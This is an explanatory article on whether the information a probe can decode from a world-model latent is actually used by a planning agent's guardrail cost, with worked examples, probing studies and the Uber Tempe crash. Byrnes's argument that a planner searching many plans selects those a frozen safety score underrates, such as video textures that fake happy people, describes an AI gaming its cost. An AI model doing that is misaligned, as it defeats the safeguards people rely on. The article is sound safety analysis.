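# Decodable Information versus Information a Guardrail Cost Uses

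## What a guardrail cost reads and what a probe reads

A guardrail cost is a safety term in the objective of an AI agent that plans. The agent, such as a robot with a camera, predicts where each of several plans would lead, assigns each a cost, and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. Part of that cost measures how far the agent would still be from its goal. The guardrail part should rise whenever a plan would hurt somebody, so that another plan has a lower total cost.

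In these agents, a neural network called the encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent, and the costs take the latent as input instead of the image. The encoder learns these numbers in training, and nobody assigns them individual meanings. So an engineer who wants to know whether a guardrail can protect people will often start by checking whether the latent contains any information about people. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the latent alone whether a person was in the image. A successful probe shows that the latent contains this information, but not that the guardrail cost uses it, because the probe and the cost are separate functions of the same latent.

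### How the agent picks a plan

The best-known proposal for such an agent comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta when he wrote it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a loop that starts with the encoder turning the current image x into a latent z₀. A second network, the world model, takes a latent and an action and predicts the latent that would follow. Feeding each prediction back in gives an imagined trajectory for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁:

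z₀ = Enc(x),  zₜ₊₁ = Pred(zₜ, aₜ)

The 2022 paper simply adds up one cost over all the time steps. In a later lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, splits it into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail costs, which apply to every state along the trajectory. With a weight λ on the guardrail, the total cost of a plan is

J(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = Task(zₙ) + λ · (Guard(z₁) + Guard(z₂) + … + Guard(zₙ))

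The planner searches for the action sequence with the smallest J. It can follow gradients where the cost is smooth, or use tree search or dynamic programming where it isn't. The robot carries out only the first action or first few, then takes a new image and plans again. Control engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control, but LeCun notes that here the world model and cost function are learned. Guard is usually a small network, called a cost head, that turns one latent into one number.

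Suppose a delivery robot can go down a corridor where somebody is standing or take a detour through an empty workshop. The corridor plan would leave it 2 metres from its goal, and the detour would leave it 6 metres away. Let Task be that distance, let λ be 10, and let Guard be 1 for each predicted latent that has the robot close to a person and 0 for the rest. If the corridor plan contains three such latents, it costs 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 against 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With λ at 1, the corridor plan would cost 5, and the robot would take it. The guardrail is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *JEPA-Shield*, a method for parking vehicles safely from camera images, where they say that finite penalties do not guarantee that a constraint holds.

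The person in the corridor can affect J only through the predicted latents z₁ to zₙ. For the guardrail to work, the encoder has to capture information about the person in z₀, the world model has to preserve it from one latent to the next, and Guard has to respond to it. A probe trained on encoded camera images tests only the first of these steps.

### What LeCun specifies and what he leaves open

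In the 2022 design, the cost consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The critic learns from stored episodes to predict the future intrinsic cost, so the planner doesn't have to simulate very far ahead. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms, and a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms for a robot include penalties for excessive force, dangerous heat and human pain. He insists that the intrinsic cost stay immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

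That paper mentions guardrails only once, in a warning that modulating the intrinsic cost in too complex a way could make them hard to control. By the 2024 lecture they have their own box in the diagram, and LeCun defines them as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, objects that LeCun's paper never explains how to build the intrinsic cost. He therefore reconstructs what LeCun might have in mind. In this reconstruction, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze its weights so that it stops learning, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

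Byrnes objects that the frozen score, like the critic that forecasts it, will be applied to situations unlike any the raters saw. Any classifier has that problem to some degree, but planning makes it worse because a planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The search therefore tends to select plans whose cost the score mistakenly puts too low. His example is an agent that discovers video textures that trigger the score for happy people when no happy people are involved.

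In the comments, a reader pointed out that LeCun's cost takes latents as input, not the video frames Byrnes had pictured. Byrnes granted that this might ease part of the problem, but he wrote, "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work", and raised two difficulties. People would have to label latents as good or bad, though a latent may mix what is in front of the camera with how the agent conceptualises it. The latents also keep changing as the encoder learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed.

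Further training can change what a fixed guardrail cost returns without changing the prediction error. Suppose training rotates the latent space, so that every latent z becomes Rz, and the world model adjusts to match. The distance between a predicted latent ẑ and the true one is unchanged, since ‖Rẑ − Rz‖ = ‖ẑ − z‖, so a training loss built on prediction error is unchanged too. But Guard, whose weights are fixed, now receives Rz instead of z and will generally return a different number. If it penalised the seventeenth entry because that entry used to rise when people were present, it may now be penalising doorways. Real training need not produce an exact rotation, but prediction error alone does not rule one out.

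One commenter suggested treating immutability as a matter of degree, by slowing the world model's learning or letting it learn only between versions of the system, so that everything attached to it can keep up. Freezing the encoder stops the drift, and robotics researchers commonly do it, but it doesn't affect which features of the scene the cost responds to.

Current planners of this type don't come with a guardrail either. LeWorldModel is a recent joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun advocates. It predicts latents without reconstructing pixels, and it plans toward the latent of a goal image. Its training loss combines prediction error with a term that stops the latents from collapsing. Kim and colleagues point out that this loss contains no safety supervision, and that latents learned this way need not expose the physical quantities that safety constraints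 depend on. Anyone who wants a guardrail has to add one and find labels for it.

### Latent safety filters

Most of the experimental evidence on these questions comes from latent safety filters, which are closely related to guardrail costs. A latent safety filter sits between an agent and its motors. It takes the latent and a proposed action, and either lets the action through or replaces it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the idea in its present form in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They wanted robots to avoid failures that nobody can write down as a formula, such as spilling the contents of an open bag.

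They start from a trained world model and a set of camera images that carry the labels safe or failed. A small network ℓ learns to give a positive number for latents of safe images and a negative one for latents of failures. On its own ℓ comes too late, since it turns negative once the sweets are already on the table. So Nakamura and colleagues train a second function, V, that looks ahead inside the world model:

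V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. (The full version averages over possible next latents and discounts the future a little.) V is negative if the robot has already failed, or if even its best available action leads to a latent from which failure is certain. At each step, the filter predicts the next latent under the proposed action. If V at that latent is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the safest action according to V.

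In one simulated run, a robot arm reached for a green block between two red ones and knocked the red ones over. ℓ classified only the last image, step 28, as a failure, while V turned negative at step 14, just as the blocks began to tip. The hardware test used a bag of Skittles and 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The team took the latents from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and trained ℓ on them separately, after the world model was finished. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. In 15 runs with the filter and 15 without, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%.

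That is good evidence that V responds to something that is correlated with spilling, but a spill count can't identify what it is. The team claims only that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", and one of their own tests shows why that qualification matters. They trained a world model for a small simulated car on data with no right turns, and the resulting filter classed some positions as hopeless even though a right turn would have avoided the obstacle.

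In that test the mistake was on the cautious side, but a mistake can also treat an unsafe state as safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can share one latent, and the filter then has to treat them alike. The same is true of any function of the latent, including a guardrail cost. If Enc(x) = Enc(x′), then Guard(Enc(x)) = Guard(Enc(x′)), however Guard was trained.

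The stage at which safety labels are introduced therefore matters. The same paper compares designs that train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, add the labels to the world model's own training loss, or train a separate encoder on safety labels alone. If a frozen encoder has discarded information about people, no later classifier can recover it. Including the labels in the training loss at least pushes the encoder to keep the information they depend on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) takes this approach and backpropagates the classifier's error through the entire world model, which, in the paper's words, "in theory" makes the latent identify the safety constraint.

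A filter blocks single actions, whereas a guardrail cost adds a penalty to whole plans. The filter's output also changes only when V crosses the threshold, so V can vary with a feature without changing what the robot does. Still, ℓ, V and Guard all compute a number from a latent, so the same doubt applies to each.

### The probe as a second reader

A probe is also a function of the latent, but the agent never uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a review of the method's use on language models, describes two separate stages of training. A model first learns its own task, producing internal states as it does so. A researcher later pairs those states with labels for some property of interest and trains a classifier to predict the property from the states. The simplest probe is linear and compares a weighted sum of the latent's numbers with a threshold. An attentive probe, which also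 learns which image patches to use, has more capacity.

A probe can have the same layers and labels as the failure classifier ℓ and read the same frozen latents. The only difference is whether the agent uses the function's output to make its decision. People may so easily infer a good guardrail from a good probe because "this latent lets me train a person detector" sounds very close to "this agent's cost depends on people".

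Belinkov asks, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" and says that early work largely assumed that it does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found direct evidence against that assumption. They trained language models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task, and a probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' internal states. But Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the more easily a probe can extract a property, the more a model's predictions tend to be consistent with it. A good probe score may then be a reason to suspect that a model uses a feature, but it doesn't replace checking whether the model does.

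A feature is *decodable* from a latent if a probe of a stated kind, trained on stated data, predicts the feature on fresh examples better than a stated baseline. All of these qualifications matter, because probes can score well above chance even on the internal states of networks with random weights, as several studies in Belinkov's review found, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

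A guardrail cost *uses* a feature if the cost changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Suppose two scenes x and x′ differ only in whether a person is there, and the robot's plan is the same in both. If the guardrail cost of the plan differs between them, the cost uses the person in that scene. The most direct test is to build such pairs and compare the costs. Use can vary between scenes, so a cost may respond to a person in good light but not in the dark. A cost can also use the person and still fail as a guardrail, because it has to rise when the person is there, and by enough to change which plan is cheapest. In the delivery example, the guardrail must add more than 4 to the corridor plan before the detour becomes cheaper.

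### A thousand frames

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frames from the delivery robot's camera, 475 show a person in a workshop, 475 show an empty corridor, 25 show a person in a corridor, and 25 show an empty workshop. Half of the frames contain a person, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. A classifier that uses only the place, answering "person" for every workshop and "no person" for every corridor, is right on 950 frames, or 95%.

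Agent A's latent has two numbers, one for person (1 or 0) and one for place (1 for workshop, 0 for corridor). Agent B's latent has only the place number. Each agent's guardrail cost equals its place number. A linear probe for "person" is 100% accurate on A. On B, the probe can do no better than predict person from place, which is 95% accurate.

The probe is 95% accurate, but it misclassifies all 25 people in corridors and all 25 empty workshops. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of person and place it handles worst, is therefore zero. Comparing the guardrail cost itself with the labels would not help either, because on 95% of these frames, for both agents, the cost is high when a person is there and low when nobody is.

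When a person enters an empty corridor, A's latent changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and B's latent stays the same. The guardrail cost remains 0 for both agents. In the earlier choice between the occupied corridor and the detour through the empty workshop, if three of the detour's predicted latents are inside the workshop, both agents compute a total cost of 2 for the corridor and 6 + 10 × 3 = 36 for the detour, so the entire guardrail penalty of 30 falls on the route with nobody in it.

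To repair agent A, it is enough to retrain its cost head on data in which person and place don't always occur together, because the latent already contains the information the head needs. No new head will help agent B, so its encoder has to change.

Whether "person" counts as decodable in B depends on the baseline. Against 50% it does. Against the 95% that anyone gets from the place alone it doesn't, and that is the fairer standard here, because the question is whether the latent has anything about people beyond where they tend to be. By that standard, two more agents fill in the remaining combinations:

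| Agent | What the latent holds | What raises the guardrail cost | Linear probe for "person" | Cost when a person enters the corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | person and place | person | 100% | rises | decodable and used |
| A | person and place | workshop | 100% | unchanged | decodable, not used |
| D | two numbers, unequal exactly when a person is there | the two numbers being unequal | 75% | rises | not decodable by a linear probe, but used |
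| B | place | workshop | 95% | unchanged | neither |

Agent D's two numbers are each 0 or 1. They are (0, 1) or (1, 0) when a person is in view and (0, 0) or (1, 1) when nobody is there, with both combinations equally likely in each case. No weighted sum with a threshold can fully separate the two cases. The best one gets three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A cost head with one hidden layer separates them perfectly, and so would a probe with one hidden layer. Such a probe would move D into the same row of results as C, but no probe of any kind can raise B above 95%.

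B scores twenty points higher than D on the linear probe, but B's robot drives down the corridor towards the person, while D's goes round through the workshop.

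## How much of the score an attentive probe supplies itself

A linear probe was too weak for agent D's latent, which is a reason to use more powerful probes. But a powerful probe can get much of its score by memorising its training examples or by computing a feature that the encoder never computed, so a high score may partly reflect the probe's own capacity.

The problem comes up with V-JEPA, a family of video encoders from Meta based on LeCun's JEPA idea. Its developers train an encoder to predict the latents of hidden parts of a video, freeze it, and then train an attentive probe for each benchmark to measure what the encoder has learned.

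### How attentive pooling works

V-JEPA's latent for a video clip is a grid of vectors. The encoder cuts a 16-frame clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and outputs one vector per patch, 1,568 in all. In the version most often tested, each vector has 1,024 numbers. To answer a question about the whole clip, a probe has to pool these vectors into one. The simplest way is to average them and apply a linear probe to the result.

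Attentive pooling replaces the equal weights of the average with learned ones. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, the paper that introduced V-JEPA, compute them in three steps:

score of patch i:  aᵢ = qᵀ W_K sᵢ

weight of patch i:  αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

pooled vector:  p = Σᵢ αᵢ W_V sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the vector of patch i. Training the probe sets the query q, the key projection W_K and the value projection W_V. The second step, a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A classifier then takes p as input, though in V-JEPA's probe p first goes through a small network with a hidden layer.

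Suppose a picture has 196 patches and a person covers 4 of them. Averaging all the patches gives the person's patches 2% of the weight. If the probe learns a query that scores those patches 5 and all the others 0, their share rises to 4e⁵ / (4e⁵ + 192), or about 76%.

An attentive probe can have far more parameters than this flexibility requires. For a yes/no label, a linear probe on 1,024 numbers has 1,025 parameters, including the bias. An attentive probe's key projection alone has 1,024 × 1,024, about 1.05 million, and its value projection can have as many again. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the key projection can do much less than its size suggests. Attentive probes usually have several heads, each with its own query and its own slice of the key projection. Head j scores a patch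 as qⱼᵀWⱼsᵢ, which equals uⱼᵀsᵢ if uⱼ = Wⱼᵀqⱼ. Sixteen heads therefore need only 16 direct queries, or 16,384 parameters, to produce any attention pattern that the full key projection allows. In a test on an image encoder, 12 heads reached the same accuracy, 75.1%, with and without the key projection.

Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to find out how much a probe contributes.

### What V-JEPA's scores include

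On Kinetics-400, a video dataset with 400 action classes, Bardes and colleagues got 56.7% accuracy with average pooling and 73.7% with attentive pooling. On Something-Something v2, where the classes depend more on motion, attentive pooling raised accuracy from 50.1% to 66.2%. They had expected a linear probe to do badly, because V-JEPA's training objective doesn't require classes to be linearly separable in the latent.

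It would be wrong to credit all 17 points on Kinetics to finding the right patches. The 56.7% appears again in the paper's appendix as the score of a plain linear probe, while the attentive probe has a hidden layer as well as learned weights. (The appendix also gives an attentive score of 80.8%, but there the probe sees several clips from each video.)

The successor, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), uses a much bigger probe, with four transformer blocks stacked on the frozen encoder. The first three let the patch vectors exchange information, and the fourth pools them. If each block has the same shape as the blocks of the 1,024-wide encoder, the probe has about 50 million weights, a sixth of that encoder's 300 million. Averaged over six benchmarks, that encoder scores 84.0% with a one-block probe and 85.6% with four blocks. The four-block score is within half a point of the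 86.0% that a billion-parameter encoder, about three times the size, scores with one block.

On most benchmarks, Assran and colleagues also train 20 classifiers at once, one for each combination of five learning rates and four strengths of regularisation, and report the most accurate. The best of 20 noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 20 classifiers had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors, the best would score about half a point too high on 20,000 test videos, which hardly matters. On 200 test images, a plausible number for a small laboratory that labels its own robot footage, it would score nearly 5 points too high. The bias is smaller in practice because classifiers trained on the same latents share many of their errors. Choosing the classifier on one set of images and scoring it on another removes the bias.

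This does little harm to the paper's purpose, which is to compare encoders under one protocol. It becomes a problem when someone reads an absolute score as a measure of the information that the latent makes available to a cost.

### A task that only memory can solve

John Hewitt and Percy Liang, computer scientists at Stanford, proposed a way to measure a probe's own contribution. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The real task for their probes was to read a word's part of speech from its vector, out of 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of grammar helps here. A probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference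 between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Vectors | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
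| untrained layers | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| untrained layers | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

On layer 1, the large hidden layer adds a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the control. The probe's 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo, because the same probe does nearly as well on the control's meaningless labels. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers the real-task score and restores much of the selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help consistently.

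A control for "person present" needs to attach random labels to something that recurs, as words do, such as the video a frame comes from. For example, we could toss a coin for each of 200 videos from the delivery robot and give every frame in a video the same label. We would then train the probe on four fifths of each video's frames and test it on the rest. The probe could only succeed by recognising the video and having memorised its label. If an attentive probe scores 96% on the real labels and 94% on the random ones, using the same split, its selectivity is 2 points, and recognising videos could explain nearly all of its success. If it scored 60% on the random labels, memorisation would be a poor explanation for its score on the real ones.

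The control fails if the test frames come from new videos, or if every frame gets its own random label. In either case, memorising the training labels doesn't help, so a probe of any size will score about 50%. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, ran a control with this weakness. They trained attentive probes to judge whether a video was physically possible, then retrained them on random labels and tested them on unseen videos. The V-JEPA probe's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 50.6%, which they take as evidence that its score depends on more than capacity. But a probe with unlimited capacity would also have fallen to chance. Testing on unseen videos does rule out memorisation of individual clips, but it doesn't show how much of the judgement the probe works out for itself.

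New videos may still show rooms that appeared in the probe's training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has two controls that would also apply to this problem. It trains probes on a language model's internal states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone predicts much of the label. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate.

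For the robot, the second control means shuffling the "person" labels among the workshop frames and, separately, among the corridor frames. In the 1,000-frame example, a probe on agent B, whose latent holds only the place, scores 95% before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity is zero. A probe on agent A drops from 100% to 95%, so its selectivity is 5 points. The shuffle gives the 95% baseline without a separate calculation.

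Researchers still dispute what a control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

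Hewitt and Liang's results support that second objection. The same linear probe gets 65.2% on the control task with ELMo's second layer and 75.7% with the untrained layers. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the vectors make the words easy to tell apart, and the same is true of videos. Low selectivity is therefore a good reason to try a smaller probe, but it doesn't prove the feature is missing.

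*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the latents. A probe's complexity then counts against it, and the paper finds that the measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probe. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy.

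### Untrained encoders

Another common baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained encoder with one whose weights are random. This encoder has learned nothing, but it still preserves much of the information in its input, since different images generally produce different latents. In the extreme case Hewitt and Liang describe, the representation loses no information, so a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A probe for people would then be a person detector that takes scrambled images as input.

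The gap between the trained and untrained encoders' scores measures how much training made the feature easier to read. Hewitt and Liang found almost no gap. Their untrained baseline used random layers on top of ELMo's ordinary word vectors. With a linear probe, it scored 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. With a probe that had a large hidden layer, the untrained baseline scored 0.1 points higher than the trained layer.

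The control task suggests that the second layer did learn something about parts of speech, even though the previous comparison alone suggests it did not. Selectivity with the linear probe was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Probes on the trained layer were less able to rely on recognising words, so Hewitt and Liang infer that they used something else that training had put there. They also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained and untrained models scored almost the same until the probe was given less data, and then the trained models scored much higher.

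It would make sense to train a person probe on both encoders, using training sets of several sizes. If the probe reaches 90% with 200 labelled frames on the trained encoder but needs 20,000 on the untrained one, training the encoder has made people much easier to find, even if the two scores eventually match. This matters for a guardrail because labelled images of people in danger are scarce.

### What a linear probe misses

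The case for attentive probes is that a small linear probe can underestimate what an encoder has learned. Psomas and colleagues argue that many encoders learn good descriptions of individual patches, but their training doesn't require them to combine these into one summary. Information about a small object is then in a few vectors, and averaging mixes it with noise from the rest.

Their benchmark on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fits that account. The probe they propose uses 32 direct queries by default. It improves on a linear probe's accuracy by less than a point for DINOv2, whose training includes a summary of the whole image. For MAE, which learns by filling in masked patches, accuracy rises from 67.7% to 75.6%, and for DiT, an image generator, from 32.7% to 57.0%. The choice of probe also changes which encoder scores higher, since MAE trails an older encoder called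 BYOL by more than six points under linear probing but narrowly beats it under attentive probing.

Extra parameters can't explain all of this. One version of the attentive probe compresses the pooled vector and has just over 200,000 parameters, a little over a quarter as many as the linear probe, yet it still scores 70.3% on MAE. (The linear probe is larger here because its classifier covers 1,000 classes. For a yes/no label, it would be the smaller of the two.) This result is the best evidence in the benchmark that attentive pooling finds information the average obscures.

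An attentive probe doesn't always score higher than a linear one. Bardes and colleagues report that DINOv2 scores 86.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 86.2% with an attentive one. For OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the attentive probe scores lower on both ImageNet and Something-Something v2. Bardes and colleagues took the linear scores from an earlier paper, so small differences may come from the set-up.

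Results from Punzo and colleagues help separate the effect of pooling from the effect of hidden layers. They used pairs of similar videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both right. On the original V-JEPA, a linear probe on averaged features got 47.5% of pairs right, and a probe with hidden layers on the same kind of average got 87.7%. An attentive probe, which had access to every patch at every moment, got 95.0%. So most of what the linear probe missed had survived the averaging, but in a form that no weighted sum could recover. For VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing masked video, the scores were 35.8%, 64.7% and 91.9%, so access to the separate patches mattered much more than it did for V-JEPA.

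The same three probes gave less consistent results on IntPhys2, a benchmark of synthetic scenes. V-JEPA scored 48.4%, 45.8% and 64.7% with the three probes in turn, and the video generator LTX-Video did slightly worse with the attentive probe than with the linear one. The training set had only 604 clips and the test set only 51 scenes, and one encoder's attentive score varied by about 12 points between training runs. With so few examples, a large probe may fail to learn a feature that is present, so a low score from a powerful probe isn't conclusive either.

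There is also a way to look at single patches with hardly any parameters. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, apply one weighted sum to every patch and keep the largest result:

û = maxₖ (wᵀzₖ + b)

This probe has 1,025 parameters for a vector of 1,024 numbers, as many as a linear probe on the average, yet it can respond to a gripper that fills a small corner of the picture. Tristram and colleagues trained it to predict measured contact force from video, using 13 frozen models. With most of the models, it could detect when contact occurred but not how hard the contact was. V-JEPA 2.1 did best. In footage from a camera on a hand-held gripper, its predicted forces had an average correlation of 0.53 with the measured forces within each contact, but explained only 17% of the variance in force. Most of the other models did worse than a constant guess at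 the average force.

That is discouraging for anyone who wants to put LeCun's penalty for excessive force on top of such an encoder, at least with a head this simple. When the researchers trained V-JEPA further on force labels, its force tracking improved, including on a dataset it had not trained on.

### Matching the probe to the cost head

For a guardrail, it matters little whether the encoder or the probe deserves the credit for a score, since the agent uses only the cost head. Suppose the head takes the average patch vector s̄ and computes

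Guard(z) = wᵀs̄ + b

Two scenes with the same average then get the same cost, however different their patches are. If an attentive probe finds people with 95% accuracy and a linear probe on s̄ reaches only 60%, the lower figure is the better guide to what this head could learn. The attentive probe's extra 35 points would not help protect anyone in front of the robot. A probe weaker than the head, as with agent D, makes the guardrail look worse than it is.

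A probe meant to inform a guardrail's design should match the cost head in pooling and in the number and width of its hidden layers, and should be trained on a similar amount of labelled data. A larger probe is still useful as a second measurement. If it succeeds where the matched probe fails, a larger cost head may solve the problem without retraining the encoder.

V-JEPA 2 shows how much the information a probe can decode may differ from the information a planner uses. The information in the latent does limit what a world model can do, as Assran and colleagues say when introducing their probing experiments, but their robot planner has nothing like the four-block probe. It searches for actions that bring the predicted latent close to the latent of a goal image, and a plain distance between latents doesn't pick out the patches that matter for safety. Adding a guardrail head as large as the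 probe would be possible but slow. The planner tries 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds before every move, so the head would have to run 8,000 times.

The matched probe should also take the same kind of latent as the head, because a guardrail cost takes predicted latents, and these may be harder to read than encoded ones. Assran and colleagues trained probes to anticipate what a cook would do a second later, and the probes did much worse with the predictor's output alone than with the encoder's.

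Even a probe with exactly the same form as the cost head differs from it in the labels or examples it learns from. Agent A's linear probe had the same form as its cost head, but the head still penalised workshops.

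## Human presence and scene context

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had never classified her as a pedestrian.

The vehicle's driving system was modular and had no learned latent or guardrail cost. Separate stages detected objects using lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras, classified each object, predicted its path and planned the vehicle's motion. Investigators could therefore look up an object's class and predicted path at each moment, which nobody can do with a latent. The crash is still relevant to learned systems because the later stages relied on an assumption about where people walk.

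### The pedestrian in Tempe

The software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". The woman's class changed repeatedly as the vehicle approached at about 44 miles per hour:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
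| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the vehicle's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from the object's class and past positions. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking towards the vehicle's lane.

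The software didn't assign pedestrians an explicit goal either, unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's measured speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continually classified them as a pedestrian. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The NTSB gives this as the reason for both the wrong path and the wrong class. The rules explain the wrong path well but the wrong class less well, since a pedestrian's goal only matters once the software has recognised a pedestrian. She was also wearing a dark coat at night and pushing a bicycle, and the timeline does not separate the effects of these from that of the missing crosswalk.

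The sensor data contained enough information to recognise the pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the data from the crash through a newer version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified her correctly at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, but it also had other changes, so the rerun doesn't show which of them mattered.

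Predicting that something was moving into the lane would have been enough for the vehicle to stop, even without the label "pedestrian". At 3.9 seconds the vehicle was still 74 metres away, and a rough calculation from the system's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres.

Other things besides a better classifier might also have saved her. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. The human operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

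The assumption about crosswalks fit that road poorly. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of it, although a nearby concert probably raised the number and the count doesn't include how many of them crossed. In Tempe, investigators could find the assumption in the design. A guardrail could learn a similar assumption without anybody writing it down, if nearly all the people in its training images were on crosswalks.

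### Fish photographs that match because of the anglers

Learned encoders can also give people too much prominence. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines why an encoder trained on images without class labels gives two photographs similar latents. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

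Their measure of similarity is the dot product of the two latents, which multiplies the latents entry by entry and adds up the results:

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the latent of image x. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation traces each of these numbers back through the network. At every layer, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the image. This gives every region i a share rₖ(i) of the k-th number. The extension that Kauffmann and colleagues use, BiLRP, does this for both images and multiplies the shares. The contribution of region i in the first image together with region j in the second is then

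R(i, j) = Σₖ rₖ(i) r′ₖ(j)

Suppose two photographs each consist of an angler and a fish, and each latent has two numbers. In the first photograph the angler contributes (3, 0) and the fish (1, 1), so the latent is (4, 1). In the second the angler contributes (2, 0) and the fish (0, 1), so the latent is (2, 1). The similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9. The two anglers account for 3 × 2 = 6 of this and the two fish for 1. The remaining 2 comes from pairing the first fish with the second angler.

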